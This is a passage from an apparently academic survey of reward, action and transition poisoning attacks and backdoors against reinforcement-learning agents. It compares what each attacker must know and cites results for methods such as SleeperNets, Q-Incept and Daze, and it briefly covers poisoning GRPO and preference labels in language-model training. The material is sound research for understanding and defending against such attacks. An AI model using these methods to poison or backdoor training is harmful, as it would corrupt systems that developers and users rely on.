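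In a ten-step version of the example, this attacker will at first sometimes execute the action worth 0.9 when the learner strays, which rewards the learner for straying. Such mistakes account for the last term in the bound on LCB-H's cost. Apart from a logarithm, that term is proportional to SAH⁴/Δmin², which can be roughly derived as follows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the attacker needs about H²/Δmin² observations of an action to establish that it is worse than the target action. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, and the attacker executes a candidate action only one in every H times the learner strays. Multiplying the number of observations by SAH and then by H gives SAH⁴/Δmin².

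Apart from the exploration term, the bound is what the α-portion attack would give at α = 1/H, which is H times the bound for an informed attacker who sets α to 1. The exploration term grows only with the logarithm of T, so it eventually becomes negligible if the learner's regret grows as the square root of T. The whole bound is then roughly H times the informed attacker's, or ten times in ten-step episodes.

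The guarantee for LCB-H also requires the learner to have low dynamic regret, a stricter standard for changing environments that many learners have not been proven to meet. Liu and Lai separately prove that the attack works on UCB-H, a Q-learning algorithm designed for a fixed environment, and that the number of actions the attacker changes grows with the logarithm of T. LCBT extends the approach to continuous actions.

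In experiments on three learning algorithms, LCB-H nearly matched an attacker who knew the MDP. However, Liu and Lai set α to 1/H for the informed attacker, who could have used 1. Their comparison therefore measures only the effect of having to find the worst action, which was small, and not the factor of H.

### Making the learners explore

An attacker can collect information more directly by changing rewards. In its first phase, U2, the attack in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by coin flip. Every policy then earns one half per step on average, so the learner has no better policy to find but still has to try everything.

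A learner that almost never tries some action cannot tell the coin-flip environment from one where that action gives slightly more or slightly less reward. Whichever policy it chose, it would probably be wrong in one of these environments. A learner with a guarantee that covers all of them must therefore try every action often enough to tell them apart. As it does, the attacker sees and records the real rewards and transitions.

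After each learner finishes, the attacker works out which MDPs are still compatible with its data. This confidence set covers a range of mean rewards for each action and a range of transition probabilities, and both ranges narrow as the attacker collects more data. In its second phase, the attacker chooses reward cuts large enough to make the target policy best by the margin ε in every MDP in the set.

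For example, suppose the attacker has estimated each of the three mean rewards to within 0.05 and wants a margin of 0.1. The best action's mean reward could be as high as 0.95 and the target action's as low as 0.45. To be safe, the attacker lowers the best action's reward by 0.95 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.6. An attacker who knew the true rewards would lower it by 0.5. Uncertainty therefore adds 0.1 to the reduction each time the learner picks that action.

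U2 stops exploring once the extra cut is at most m for every action, where m is a number that the attacker chooses. With L learners taking T steps each, its average cost per step satisfies, with probability at least 1 − 4p,

$$\text{Cost}(T,L)\le\frac{k_0}{L}\Big(\lVert R\rVert_\infty+\sigma\sqrt{2\log\tfrac{2k_0T}{p}}+1+\lambda\Big)+\big(\lVert\Delta^{*}\rVert_\infty+\lambda+m\big)\frac{\text{SubOpt}(T,\varepsilon,p/L)}{T}$$

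Here k₀ limits how many learners the attacker uses for exploration, σ measures the noise in the rewards, and Δ* is the cut that an informed attacker would make. Setting k₀ and m to zero gives the bound for an attacker who knows the MDP. An attacker who doesn't know it cannot make both small, because when m is small, halving it roughly quadruples the data needed and with it k₀.

Exploration requires little interference per learner on average only if there are many learners. If 50 out of 1,000 learners receive coin flips for their whole training, exploration affects 5% of all steps. If there were only one learner, exploration would take up its whole training and leave no learner to attack. An attacker with recordings of earlier learners can skip the coin flips and compute its reward cuts from them, but it must change rewards more if the recordings cover some actions poorly. A yes-or-no column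 for knowledge of the MDP does not record how much data the attacker has, which is the useful distinction here.

In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) criticise U2 because its total cost contains a term that grows in proportion to T. Ignoring less important factors, they put the total at T log L + L√T. This is consistent with the low average cost in the U2 paper, because dividing the total by the LT steps that all the learners take gives (log L)/L + 1/√T, which is small when both L and T are large.

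Their alternative targets a single learner and never estimates the transitions. When the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker takes the lowest plausible reward for the target action and subtracts a margin. It also subtracts the largest difference that the remaining steps could make to the total reward, based on its estimates of the highest and lowest rewards anywhere. The attacker reports the result as the learner's reward, and the learner cannot recover the loss later, whatever state its action leads to.

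Rangi and colleagues calculate that this attack requires more tampering than one with full knowledge, by a factor that grows only as the square root of log T. Individual changes can still be extreme. In the ten-step version of the example, with accurate estimates and a margin of 0.1, the attacker reports a reward of 0.5 − 0.1 − 9 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −6.8 for a departure on the first step. If actions don't affect later steps, an attacker who knew this could report 0.4 instead.

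### Changing rewards and actions together

An attacker could not pass off a reward of −6.8 as genuine in a system whose rewards always lie between 0 and 1. For such systems, Rangi and colleagues propose an attack that needs no estimates. When the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of zero.

The environment always receives the target action, so the learner's choice has no effect on the next state. It affects only the immediate reward, which is positive on average for the target action and zero for any other action. The attacker doesn't need to know what the other actions would have done.

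In the example, the learner sees rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0, so a learner with a regret of 200 strays at most 400 times, compared with a limit of 500 for the best-informed attacker who could only replace actions. A second channel therefore helps the attacker more here than complete knowledge of the environment. However, the attacker makes two changes each time the learner strays, and the bound becomes large if the target action's own reward is close to zero. For a learner whose regret grows as the square root of T, the number of changes grows at the same rate apart from logarithms, and Rangi and colleagues show that no attack can guarantee slower growth against every such learner.

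### Targets that full knowledge cannot force

When rewards are limited to the range from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change only rewards, or only actions, and who leaves target actions untouched cannot make the agent learn some target policies. Rangi and colleagues prove this with an example that has two states and two-step episodes. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other state. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and moving always gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to stay in both states.

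From the first state, staying twice earns 0.5, while moving and then staying earns the reward for moving plus 0.6. Even if the attacker cuts the reward for moving to zero, moving is still better by 0.1. An attacker who could report a reward of −0.2 for moving would succeed. One who can only replace actions can turn the move into a stay, but then both choices earn 0.5 and the learner has no reason to prefer the target (in Liu and Lai's terms, the minimum gap is zero). Knowing the MDP lets the attacker predict that the attack will fail, but doesn't help it succeed.

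*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for attacks on rewards. It applies to linear MDPs, in which a fixed list of numbers, called features, describes each state and action together, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. The attacker looks for new reward weights that leave the rewards for target actions unchanged and make those actions best by the largest possible margin.

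If that margin is positive, the attacker can force the target policy on any no-regret learner at a cost that grows more slowly than T. Otherwise, the attack fails against at least one standard learning algorithm unless its cost grows in proportion to T. A weight affects all actions that share a feature, so the attacker may be unable to make one action look worse without also changing the target action's reward. In the two-state example, the largest margin is −0.1, which matches the 0.1 by which moving stayed ahead.

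Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe an attacker who does not know the rewards or transitions. It spends roughly the first √T of T episodes steering the learner towards the target policy and collecting data, then penalises departures from that policy. Under certain conditions, its cost grows roughly as T^(3/4). With full knowledge, the cost would grow roughly as √T against a learner with √T regret. Over a million episodes, T^(3/4) is about 31,600 and √T is 1,000, before constants. Both figures come from upper bounds, so part of the difference may be due to how the bounds were proved.

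A negative result is also less informative for this attacker, because the target may be unattainable or the attacker's data or method may simply have been inadequate.

The experiments used a neural network to learn linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. For each task, the team collected 100 approximations that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. Attacks produced the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable approximations and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. The same task could yield either kind, depending on how training turned out. The results therefore support using the test to predict whether an attack will succeed on a given approximation, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that it may not guarantee anything about the original task.

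### Altering transitions without knowing them

Both the informed transition attack and the test for linear MDPs require the attacker to know the transition probabilities. Li proposes a way to poison rewards and transitions together without this knowledge. After the environment moves to a new state, the attacker sometimes reports a different one, drawn at random from all the states that could have followed. For each state-action pair, the attacker chooses how often to do this and which false reward to give.

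The attacker looks for the smallest changes to the rewards and transitions that give the target actions higher Q-values than the other actions by a fixed margin. Solving this optimisation problem exactly would require knowing the transition probabilities, so the attacker improves its choices gradually, using each observed transition as a sample.

A straightforward version of this would need two independent next states from the same state and action, because the formula for each update multiplies two transition probabilities. A real environment gives only one next state at a time. Li avoids this problem by splitting the optimisation into two nested parts, neither of which needs a second sample.

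The test was a small maze in which the agent received a reward of -1 for each move, -5 on certain grey squares and +10 for reaching the exit. Without the attack, an agent trained by Q-learning would turn right at one junction and avoid the grey squares. The attacker wanted it to go down and cross them. Over five runs the agent learned to do so, and its Q-value for going down exceeded its Q-value for going right by 1.0, the margin the attacker had set.

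The maze test removes much of the difficulty of not knowing the environment. In every round, the environment supplied one transition for each state-action pair, so the attacker saw every pair equally often. The entire first phase of U2 is meant to achieve this even coverage.

The attacker also raised the reward for going down, a target action. By Rakhsha and colleagues' argument, it would have to add this extra reward every time the agent went down. Li's objective counts the size of the changes to the environment once and does not add it up over time. Li gives no bound on the total over time and leaves a proof that the method converges for future work.

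### What "no knowledge" includes

Attackers described as having no prior knowledge of the environment still start with a lot of information, and all those discussed here start with a target policy.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What else it knows beforehand | Price of not knowing the MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB-H | Actions | States, actions, length of episodes and of training, range of rewards | A factor of H, an exploration term and a stricter condition on the learner |
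| U2 | Rewards | States, actions, discount factor, distribution of starting states, noise level | Up to k₀ learners used for exploration, and up to m extra per departure |
| Rangi and colleagues, rewards only | Rewards | States, actions, length of episodes and of training, noise level, range of mean rewards | A factor that grows as the square root of log T |
| Rangi and colleagues, combined | Rewards and actions | The lowest possible reward | None, but the attacker needs both channels |
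| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Rewards | Features, a set of states that the learner will not leave, type of learning algorithm | A bound that grows as T^(3/4) |
| Li | Rewards and next states | Which states can follow each state and action | No bound |

Some of this knowledge is easy to obtain. Anyone can see which buttons a game has, and a guess at the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, may work well enough. The list of states is harder to obtain. The seller posting fake reviews would have to know every situation that the site's ranking system distinguishes. Li calls it a mild assumption that the attacker knows which states can follow which, since the attacker could learn this by watching, but the tests supplied this knowledge from the start.

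The largest hidden assumption is probably the target policy, which specifies an action for every state. Choosing a harmful policy requires some idea of what the actions do. To make a simulated two-legged robot run backwards, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues changed the rewards in a copy of the environment, trained an agent there and used its policy as the target. An outsider without such a copy could not have done this.

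In one experiment, Liu and Lai chose the target policy at random after excluding the worst action in each state, so that the minimum gap would be positive. The attack didn't use knowledge of the MDP, but they needed that knowledge to select a target that the theorem covers. A real attacker who knew nothing about the environment could pick a target with a minimum gap of zero and discover this only after many failed attempts. Liu and Lai's later multi-agent attack computes its target policy from a reward function, which partly removes the need to know the MDP when choosing a target.

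### Language models

In RL for language models, by contrast, an attacker can usually predict the MDP's transitions but may not know its reward. The state is usually the text so far, and an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), so anyone who knows the state and the action can predict the next state, unless the model also calls outside tools whose replies are uncertain.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines attacks on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that generates several answers to each prompt, scores them by a fixed rule and reinforces the better ones. When several computers share this work, they all use the same prompts, and each scores the collected answers itself. A malicious participant therefore knows both the scoring rule and the transitions, which amounts to knowing the MDP. Within 20 rounds of training, the attack could poison more than 60% of the answers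 from the honest participants' models.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rules out such a participant by assuming central training on trusted computers. Its attacker can corrupt the human preference labels that developers often use to train a reward model. It can, for instance, train the model to favour harmful answers whenever a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. This attacker has less need to know the reward in advance, because the labels it corrupts help determine that reward. GRPO with a fixed scoring rule uses no preference labels, so an attacker would have none to corrupt even if it knew the rule exactly.

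## Whether the attacker must know the learner's algorithm

An attacker who knows the MDP can work out which policy a competent learner will eventually settle on. The learner's algorithm determines how long the learner takes to get there and what it tries on the way. Comparison tables usually have one column for knowledge of the algorithm, although attackers can differ in how much of it they know.

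An attacker targeting the Q-learning agent in the five-state chain might know only that the agent uses Q-learning. The attacker might also know the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience moves an entry in the table of Q-values. An attacker with more access could read the learner's current internal state. For Q-learning this is the table, and for a deep RL agent it is the neural network's weights plus any stored experience. An attacker might also have write access to the training data. This is a power rather than a kind of knowledge, but it often lets the attacker manage without knowing the algorithm.

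### How much each reward must change

Zhang and colleagues asked what an attacker gains by reading the internal state of a Q-learning agent. Their attacker can change each reward by at most Δ. They define attack cost as the number of steps on which the learner's Q-table disagrees with the target policy in at least one state that matters to the attacker. They don't count the number or size of the changes.

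They first prove a limit that applies to every such attacker. After enough training, the learner's Q-values satisfy

$$\big|\,Q_t(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\,\big|\;\le\;\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where Q* is the value without an attack and γ is the discount factor. A change of Δ on every step adds up to Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ and so on, which comes to Δ/(1 − γ). The attacker can raise one action by this much and lower another by the same amount. If the true values of the two actions are further apart than the sum of these shifts, the better action stays ahead.

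In the version of the chain that Zhang and colleagues tested, γ is 0.9, and bumping into the wall at the left-hand end is worth about 0.139 less than going right. To make the agent prefer the wall, the attacker needs a Δ of at least (1 − 0.9) × 0.139 / 2, or 0.0069. If Δ is smaller, the agent eventually learns the best policy even if the attacker reads the Q-table at every step, so knowing the algorithm doesn't help the attacker below this threshold.

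Other environments have two lower thresholds instead of one. The learner always finds the best policy below the first. Between the two, the attacker cannot make the target policy last, but the learner may not find the best policy either.

There is also an upper threshold, above which an attack is certain to work:

$$\Delta_3=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_{s}\,\max\{0,\,g(s)\}$$

Here g(s) is the value of the best unwanted action in state s minus the value of the best target action, both without an attack. The outer maximum covers only the states in which the attacker cares what the agent does. In the chain this gives 0.95 × 0.139 = 0.132. Zhang and colleagues prove the result by constructing a non-adaptive attack, which ignores the learner's progress. The attacker first decides what the final Q-table should contain. In each state it cares about, it adds Δ/(1 + γ) to the true values of the target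 actions and subtracts the same amount from the others. It then works out the rewards for which this table would be correct and feeds them to the learner. Q-learning converges to the table by itself, so the attacker never has to observe the learner's Q-table.

For Δ between 0.0069 and 0.132, the theory doesn't establish whether an attack can succeed. In the experiments, every attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on the chain worked with Δ at 0.1, so the upper threshold is higher than it needs to be. They suggest that designers protect agents by choosing rewards that leave a large gap between the best action and the rest.

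### Reading the Q-table

The Fast Adaptive Attack (FAA), from the same paper, needs the Q-table and the learning rate at every step. When the learner takes an action that the attacker wants, the attacker adds just enough reward to make that action the highest entry for the current state:

$$\delta_t=\frac{1}{\alpha_t}\Big[\max_{a\ \text{unwanted}}Q_t(s_t,a)-Q'_{t+1}(s_t,a_t)+\eta\Big]_+$$

Here α is the learning rate, Q′ is the value the entry would take without interference, and η is a small margin. When the learner takes an unwanted action, the attacker lowers the reward in the same way.

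Suppose "right" has an entry of 0.5, "left" is about to get an entry of 0.2, and the margin is 0.1. If the learning rate is 0.9, the attacker adds 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, to the reward, and "left" gets 0.6 instead. If the learning rate were 0.1, the same 0.44 would raise "left" only to about 0.24, and "right" would stay ahead. The attacker therefore needs to know the learning rate as well as the table.

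Changing preferences in this way works only in states that the learner visits, so FAA also steers the learner towards the target states. It first picks the target state furthest from the start and temporarily rewards the learner for heading there. Once the learner prefers the target action in that state, FAA moves on to the next furthest. The order matters because, for example, a learner first taught to go right in the second position from the left would have trouble reaching the left-hand end.

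Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected cost of FAA is at most

$$\frac{k\,|S|\,|A|\,H}{1-\varepsilon}+\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{k}D_\varepsilon$$

where k is the number of target states, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the longest possible episode. The learner picks an action at random on a share ε of its steps, and Dε is the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, taking the best route.

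The bound requires that the attacker be free to make every change as large as the method needs. In the chain, this meant a Δ of 1, more than seven times the upper threshold for the non-adaptive attack. There must also be few target states. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the factor in the second term is 20 to the power k, which is 20 for one target state and 160,000 for four. The bound stays polynomial in the number of states only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of that number.

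On the five-state chain, the Q-table did not match the target for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps under the non-adaptive attack with Δ at 0.2, and for about 30 steps under FAA with Δ at 1. Part of this difference comes from the larger Δ, so Zhang and colleagues also compared attacks at equal limits. Reading the Q-table helped much more when the attacker could make large changes. As Δ rose, the adaptive attacks improved greatly and the non-adaptive ones only slightly, but with Δ at 0.1 the adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones.

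The attacker also needs a good way to use what it reads from the Q-table. Zhang and colleagues trained attackers with TD3, a standard deep RL algorithm for continuous actions. An attacker that learned to improve on FAA shortened the attack on the five-state chain from 30 steps to 13. One that learned from scratch, with the same view of the Q-table, did not force all the target actions in any of four tests, probably because it rarely reached the states that mattered.

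The clearest result is that, on chains with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states and Δ at 2, the cost of the best non-adaptive attack grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew linearly. The theorem for FAA doesn't predict the linear growth. Its bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain, because the target policy specifies an action in every position before the goal and k therefore grows too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a tighter bound may be possible.

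### Does a no-regret learner remove the difference?

LCB-H and U2 never read the learner's internal state, yet their cost bounds don't grow exponentially with the number of states. Both attacks assume a no-regret learner, whereas Zhang and colleagues attack an ε-greedy one, which acts at random on a fraction ε of steps and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. The exponential cost may come from the ε-greedy learner's poor exploration.

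The proof supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues bound the cost of the non-adaptive attack by a multiple of L⁵, where L is the time the learner may need to try every action in every state. For an ε-greedy learner, L can grow exponentially with the number of states, as it does in the chain.

The agent in their chain starts next to the goal, and the target policy is to go right everywhere except at the left-hand end. With ε at 0.1, an agent that already prefers "right" steps left only 5% of the time. The formulas in their appendix give an average of 20 steps to move one place left, 420 to move two places and 8,040 to reach the end. Each further state multiplies the time by about 19. The non-adaptive attack's measured time of 9,430 steps is of the same order, because the attacker cannot make the left-hand end attractive until the agent gets there, whereas FAA is fast because it lures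 the agent there.

If a learner tried everything in polynomial time, the same theorem would give the non-adaptive attack a polynomial cost. But the definition of no-regret concerns only the long run, so a no-regret learner could waste an exponentially long time at the start before trying everything. The cost bounds of LCB-H and U2 are useful against learners with a good bound on their regret, such as UCB-H, but of little use against a learner that meets only the definition.

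The papers also use different measures of success. A learner that always goes right in this chain, starting beside the goal, never sees the wall and so never departs from the target policy. If the attacker has made the target policy optimal, this learner has no regret either. By Liu and Lai's measure, the attack has succeeded without the attacker changing anything, but by Zhang and colleagues' it fails on every step, because the learner hasn't learned to prefer the wall. Zhang and colleagues point out that, without random exploration, just rewarding the target policy would never bring this agent to the left-hand end.

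Slow exploration accounts for the exponential growth, but assuming a no-regret learner only avoids part of the problem. A theorem that counts departures from the target behavior only in situations the agent meets gives no guarantee to an attacker who wants the agent to misbehave in a rare situation. Rakhsha and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every policy visits every state.

The two groups of theorems also cover different learners. An ε-greedy agent with a fixed ε of 0.1 is not a no-regret learner, because in the chain it takes a wrong step 5% of the time, however long it trains. An attacker who intervened at every wrong step would do so on about 5,000 of every 100,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues ran their chain experiments only on ε-greedy Q-learning, so these tests cannot show how a non-adaptive attack would fare against a learner that explores well.

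Most deep RL algorithms in common use, including the standard versions of DQN, A2C, ACKTR, PPO and TD3, have no general no-regret guarantee either. DQN replaces the Q-table with a neural network and normally uses ε-greedy exploration. A2C, ACKTR and PPO are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy network directly towards actions that turned out well, and they can settle on a mediocre policy. Theorists have proved regret bounds for some modified algorithms in restricted environments, but these proofs don't cover the versions that engineers usually run. The evidence on attacks against deep RL therefore has to come mainly from experiments.

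### Predicting the learner's next update

The learner's internal state is harder for an attacker to exploit when it consists of a large neural network. Zhang and colleagues extended their approach to a DQN agent that balances a pole on a cart, but froze all of its network except the last layer so that the attacker had less to process. Their trained attacker ruined the agent's performance much faster than one that subtracted 1.1 from every reward.

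VA2C-P, the attack by Sun and colleagues on policy-gradient learners, uses knowledge of the algorithm to run the learner's next update in advance. The attacker keeps an imitating policy, its own copy or estimate of the learner's policy. After the learner collects a batch of experience, the attacker calculates the policy that the clean batch would produce. It then searches for the most damaging change within its limit and calculates the policy that the altered batch would produce.

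To lower the learner's reward, the attacker has to know which changes to the policy would be harmful. An estimate from the batch alone would be very noisy with few episodes, so the attacker trains an adversarial critic, a second network that predicts how much reward will follow from each state. It trains the critic on the true data before altering anything, so the critic can be more accurate than the learner's value estimates, which come from poisoned data.

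The attacker can poison only some rounds, so it saves its attacks for updates that are easy to disrupt. It compares the policies that the clean and altered batches would produce, and attacks if the difference is large compared with earlier rounds. Suppose it may poison 30 of 100 rounds and has poisoned 12 of the first 40. It has 18 attacks left for 60 rounds, so it attacks if the current difference is among the largest 30% so far.

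The method looks only one update ahead, because the best attack over all of training would depend on experience that the learner hasn't collected yet. An attacker who doesn't know the MDP cannot simulate that experience.

Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P on four algorithms: PPO, A2C, ACKTR and the basic policy-gradient method. The five environments ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling simulated walking robots. In almost all cases VA2C-P lowered rewards more than a version that used the same changes but chose its rounds at random. An attacker that also chose its changes at random often achieved little and sometimes helped the learner. An attacker that could switch between altering states, actions and rewards did better than one that could alter only one of them.

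In these tests the attacker copied the learner's policy exactly. The black-box version does less damage but still works. In that version, the attacker starts with a policy that isn't a copy of the learner's and updates it with the same data and algorithm the learner uses. Errors in the imitation can build up because the attacker never checks it against the learner's real weights. The attacker still needs to know whether the learner is running PPO, A2C or something else in order to calculate the next update.

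Whether an attack works can depend on the type of algorithm the learner uses. Behzadan and Munir designed a method for DQN that alters each observed state until the agent prefers the target action, and Sun and colleagues adapted it for policy-gradient agents. A DQN agent normally takes the action with the highest score, so the target action only has to score slightly higher than the others. A policy-gradient agent picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so if the attacker raises the target action's probability to 0.51, the agent still does something else 49% of the time. The adapted method mostly failed to teach agents to go right, while VA2C-P succeeded with smaller changes.

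### Editing finished episodes

Some attackers use access to the training data instead of knowledge of the algorithm. A backdoor attack trains an agent to behave normally until it observes a trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, and then to take an action the attacker chose. Researchers usually report the success rate, which is how often the agent takes that action when it sees the trigger, and check that its performance without the trigger hasn't suffered.

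*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) distinguishes attackers by when they tamper with the data. An inner-loop attacker adds the trigger to an observation while the agent is acting, sees what the agent does, and must choose a false reward before the next step. An outer-loop attacker waits until the episode is over, then edits the recorded states and rewards before the learner trains on them.

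Waiting helps because the attacker then knows what happened later in the episode. Suppose that, in a state with the trigger, the target action leads to a future reward of 2 and another action leads to 10. TrojDRL, an earlier inner-loop attack, gives a reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. Without discounting, the totals are 3 and 9, so the agent ignores the trigger. SleeperNets also subtracts the reward the agent collected afterwards, which makes the totals 1 and −1, so the agent learns to take the target action. The attacker then corrects the reward on the previous step so that the altered reward doesn't make the agent seek out or avoid states that lead to the one with the trigger.

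Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this scheme, every optimal policy takes the target action when the trigger appears and acts optimally otherwise. The attacker doesn't need to know how the learner finds such a policy. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that PPO or DQN will find one.

In experiments on PPO agents, SleeperNets had a success rate of 100% in all six environments, including a simulated motorway, a trading task and two Atari games. On the motorway, where the agent had to merge into traffic, TrojDRL reached 57% and BadRL, another earlier attack, 0.2%. Rathbun and colleagues had weakened both earlier attacks to bring their access closer to that of SleeperNets. Their version of TrojDRL couldn't override the agent's actions, and their version of BadRL used a handmade trigger instead of an optimised one. The results therefore compare ways of changing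 rewards and don't show how the full versions would have performed.

SleeperNets also depends on whether the developer clips rewards to a fixed range before training, which the attacker may not control. Many developers do this, and *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) found that it often disables the attack. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where ordinary rewards lay between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from −5 to 6. When the attackers had to keep rewards within the normal range, the success rate of SleeperNets fell to 56% in Q\*bert and to 0% in Frogger, with the trigger on 0.3% of steps. In Breakout it stayed at 100%.

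The paper's own attack, Q-Incept, stays within the range by also editing the recorded actions. The attacker trains a Q-network on the agent's clean experience and uses it to find steps on which the agent did unusually well. It then adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. For example, if a driving agent went forward safely, the edited record might show that it saw the trigger, turned right and did well. In the four Atari games, Q-Incept had a success rate of 100% at the highest poisoning rates tested. In CAGE-2, a task about defending a computer network, its success rate was 93%, but it fell below 5% when the recorded actions were left unchanged.

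Better knowledge of the environment helped Q-Incept on the motorway, where it was weakest. Its success rate there was only 62%, apparently because the PPO agent learned faster than the attacker's Q-network. The rate rose to 93% when Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a Q-network pretrained in the same environment.

A Q-Incept attacker doesn't calculate the learner's updates, but may still need to know which kind of algorithm the learner uses. PPO uses each episode soon after collecting it and then discards it. DQN keeps old experience in a replay buffer and draws on it repeatedly, so a false record that was convincing early in training can lose its effect later. For DQN, Rathbun and colleagues changed the attack so that it altered records just after the learner had drawn them from the buffer. The modified attack succeeded 93% of the time in Q\*bert with the trigger on 0.5% of steps.

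### Attacking through the simulator

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who writes a simulator and persuades others to train their robots in it, but cannot access the learner's data. Many robotics simulators receive an action and return a state, while the user's own code calculates the reward, so the attacker can't see or change the reward. The attacker also knows neither the task nor the learner's algorithm.

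The attack, Daze, punishes the agent through the simulator, which occasionally adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger and the agent carries on. If the agent takes any other action, the simulator ignores its choices and executes random actions for several steps (eight in the Atari games). Acting at random usually earns less reward than acting sensibly, so the agent learns to take the target action when the trigger appears.

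The proof assumes that random behaviour is never part of an optimal policy. If all actions led to equally good results, the punishment would not make the agent worse off. In practice, the punishment works as long as the agent soon afterwards reaches some states where random actions do harm.

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three algorithms that learn in quite different ways:

| Learner | Environments | Steps with trigger | Success rate of Daze |
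|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Three simulated robots | 1% | 92% to 99% |
| PPO | Four Atari games | 0.3% | 98% to 99.9% |
| TD3 | The same three robots | 1% | 99.5% to 100% |
| DQN | Q\*bert | 0.3% | 97% |
| DQN | Breakout | 0.3% | 74% |
| DQN | Breakout | 1% | 90% |

They used the same punishment length throughout, which supports their claim that the attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm. The weaker result for DQN in Breakout shows that the algorithm can still affect how well the attack works. They suggest that TD3 is especially vulnerable because it learns that the states where it loses control are bad, and so directly lowers its estimate of the value of any action that leads to them. PPO has to learn this from the total reward over whole stretches of play, which is a noisier signal.

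For the one-legged hopping robot, the paper lists exactly the same score for an unpoisoned TD3 agent as for an unpoisoned PPO agent. This is probably a copying error, so that row can't show whether Daze harmed the TD3 agent's normal hopping.

On the simulated robots with PPO, adapted versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets did much worse than Daze. TrojDRL had success rates of 20% to 66%, and SleeperNets 0% to 8%. Both were designed for short lists of actions, and the Daze team adapted them to continuous actions. Daze also disturbed more of the training, because it had steps under random control in addition to those with the trigger. The team reports that adding more triggers didn't help the other attacks. In the Atari games, where the older methods needed no adaptation, SleeperNets reached 100% and Daze came close.

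Most of these tests used an artificial signal for the trigger, but the team also trained two real robots in its own simulators. For these robots, the trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. When the foam was in view, the first robot drove into another robot at a crossing, and the second spun round and dropped the ball it was carrying.

### Do the two loops need equal access?

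Rathbun and colleagues state in the SleeperNets paper that an outer-loop attack "requires the same level of adversarial access" as an inner-loop attack, and they repeat this in the Q-Incept paper. If this is true, the outer loop gives an attacker more information without requiring more access, and comparisons between SleeperNets and TrojDRL are fair in this respect.

The claim follows from the assumption that both kinds of attacker have broken into the machine on which the agent trains, and can see every state, action and reward as well as the finished episodes. An attacker with that access could choose either loop.

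Other attackers have no such choice. The user who pretends to be angry with a chatbot changes rewards one at a time and cannot edit earlier conversations. Someone who writes a malicious simulator can change the next state but cannot access the learner's records. Daze, written by the three SleeperNets researchers and Lin, acknowledges that outer-loop attacks often require malware that can reach the training machine's memory, whereas an inner-loop attack needs only a simulator. This contradicts the earlier claim as a general statement, but the claim still holds for an intruder who already has access to the training machine.

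| Attack | Type of algorithm it must know | Hyperparameters it uses | Internal state it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive attack | Q-learning | Discount factor | None | Rewards, during the episode |
| FAA | Q-learning | Discount factor, learning rate, share of random actions | The Q-table | Rewards, during the episode |
| LCB-H | None, but the learner must have low regret | None | None | Actions, during the episode |
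| VA2C-P, white-box | The exact policy-gradient algorithm | Those needed to calculate an update | The policy | Recorded states, actions or rewards |
| VA2C-P, black-box | The exact policy-gradient algorithm | Those needed to calculate an update | None | Recorded states, actions or rewards |
| SleeperNets | None | Discount factor | None | Recorded states and rewards |
| Q-Incept | Whether the learner reuses old data | Discount factor | None | Recorded states, actions and rewards |
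| Daze | None | None | None | States and the effect of actions, during the episode |

Rathbun and colleagues describe Daze as working under a more restricted threat model than its predecessors. This is true of rewards, which SleeperNets must read and change. But Daze can take control away from the agent for several steps at a time, while SleeperNets never alters what happens in the environment, so neither attacker's access includes all of the other's. A company that trains on a secure machine but downloads its simulator from a stranger is exposed to Daze but not to SleeperNets.

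## Whether access to gradients makes an attack stronger

Most attacks that use gradients target a victim policy that has finished training, though VA2C-P uses its imitating policy to predict a learner's next update. Against a trained policy, gradients mainly save the attacker a long search. They help greatly when the agent sees images but much less when it observes a few numbers. Some published advantages of white-box or black-box attacks are due more to planning or training than to gradients.

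### What a gradient tells an attacker

A gradient lists how much a network's output would change if each input changed slightly. For a driving policy that reads camera images, it shows whether brightening a given pixel would make braking more or less likely. The gradient of a critic shows whether the same change would raise or lower the critic's estimate of future reward.

The simplest way to use this information is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied to Atari agents in 2017. The attacker picks a quantity J that it wants to increase, such as the probability that the agent abandons its preferred action. It then moves every input by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises J:

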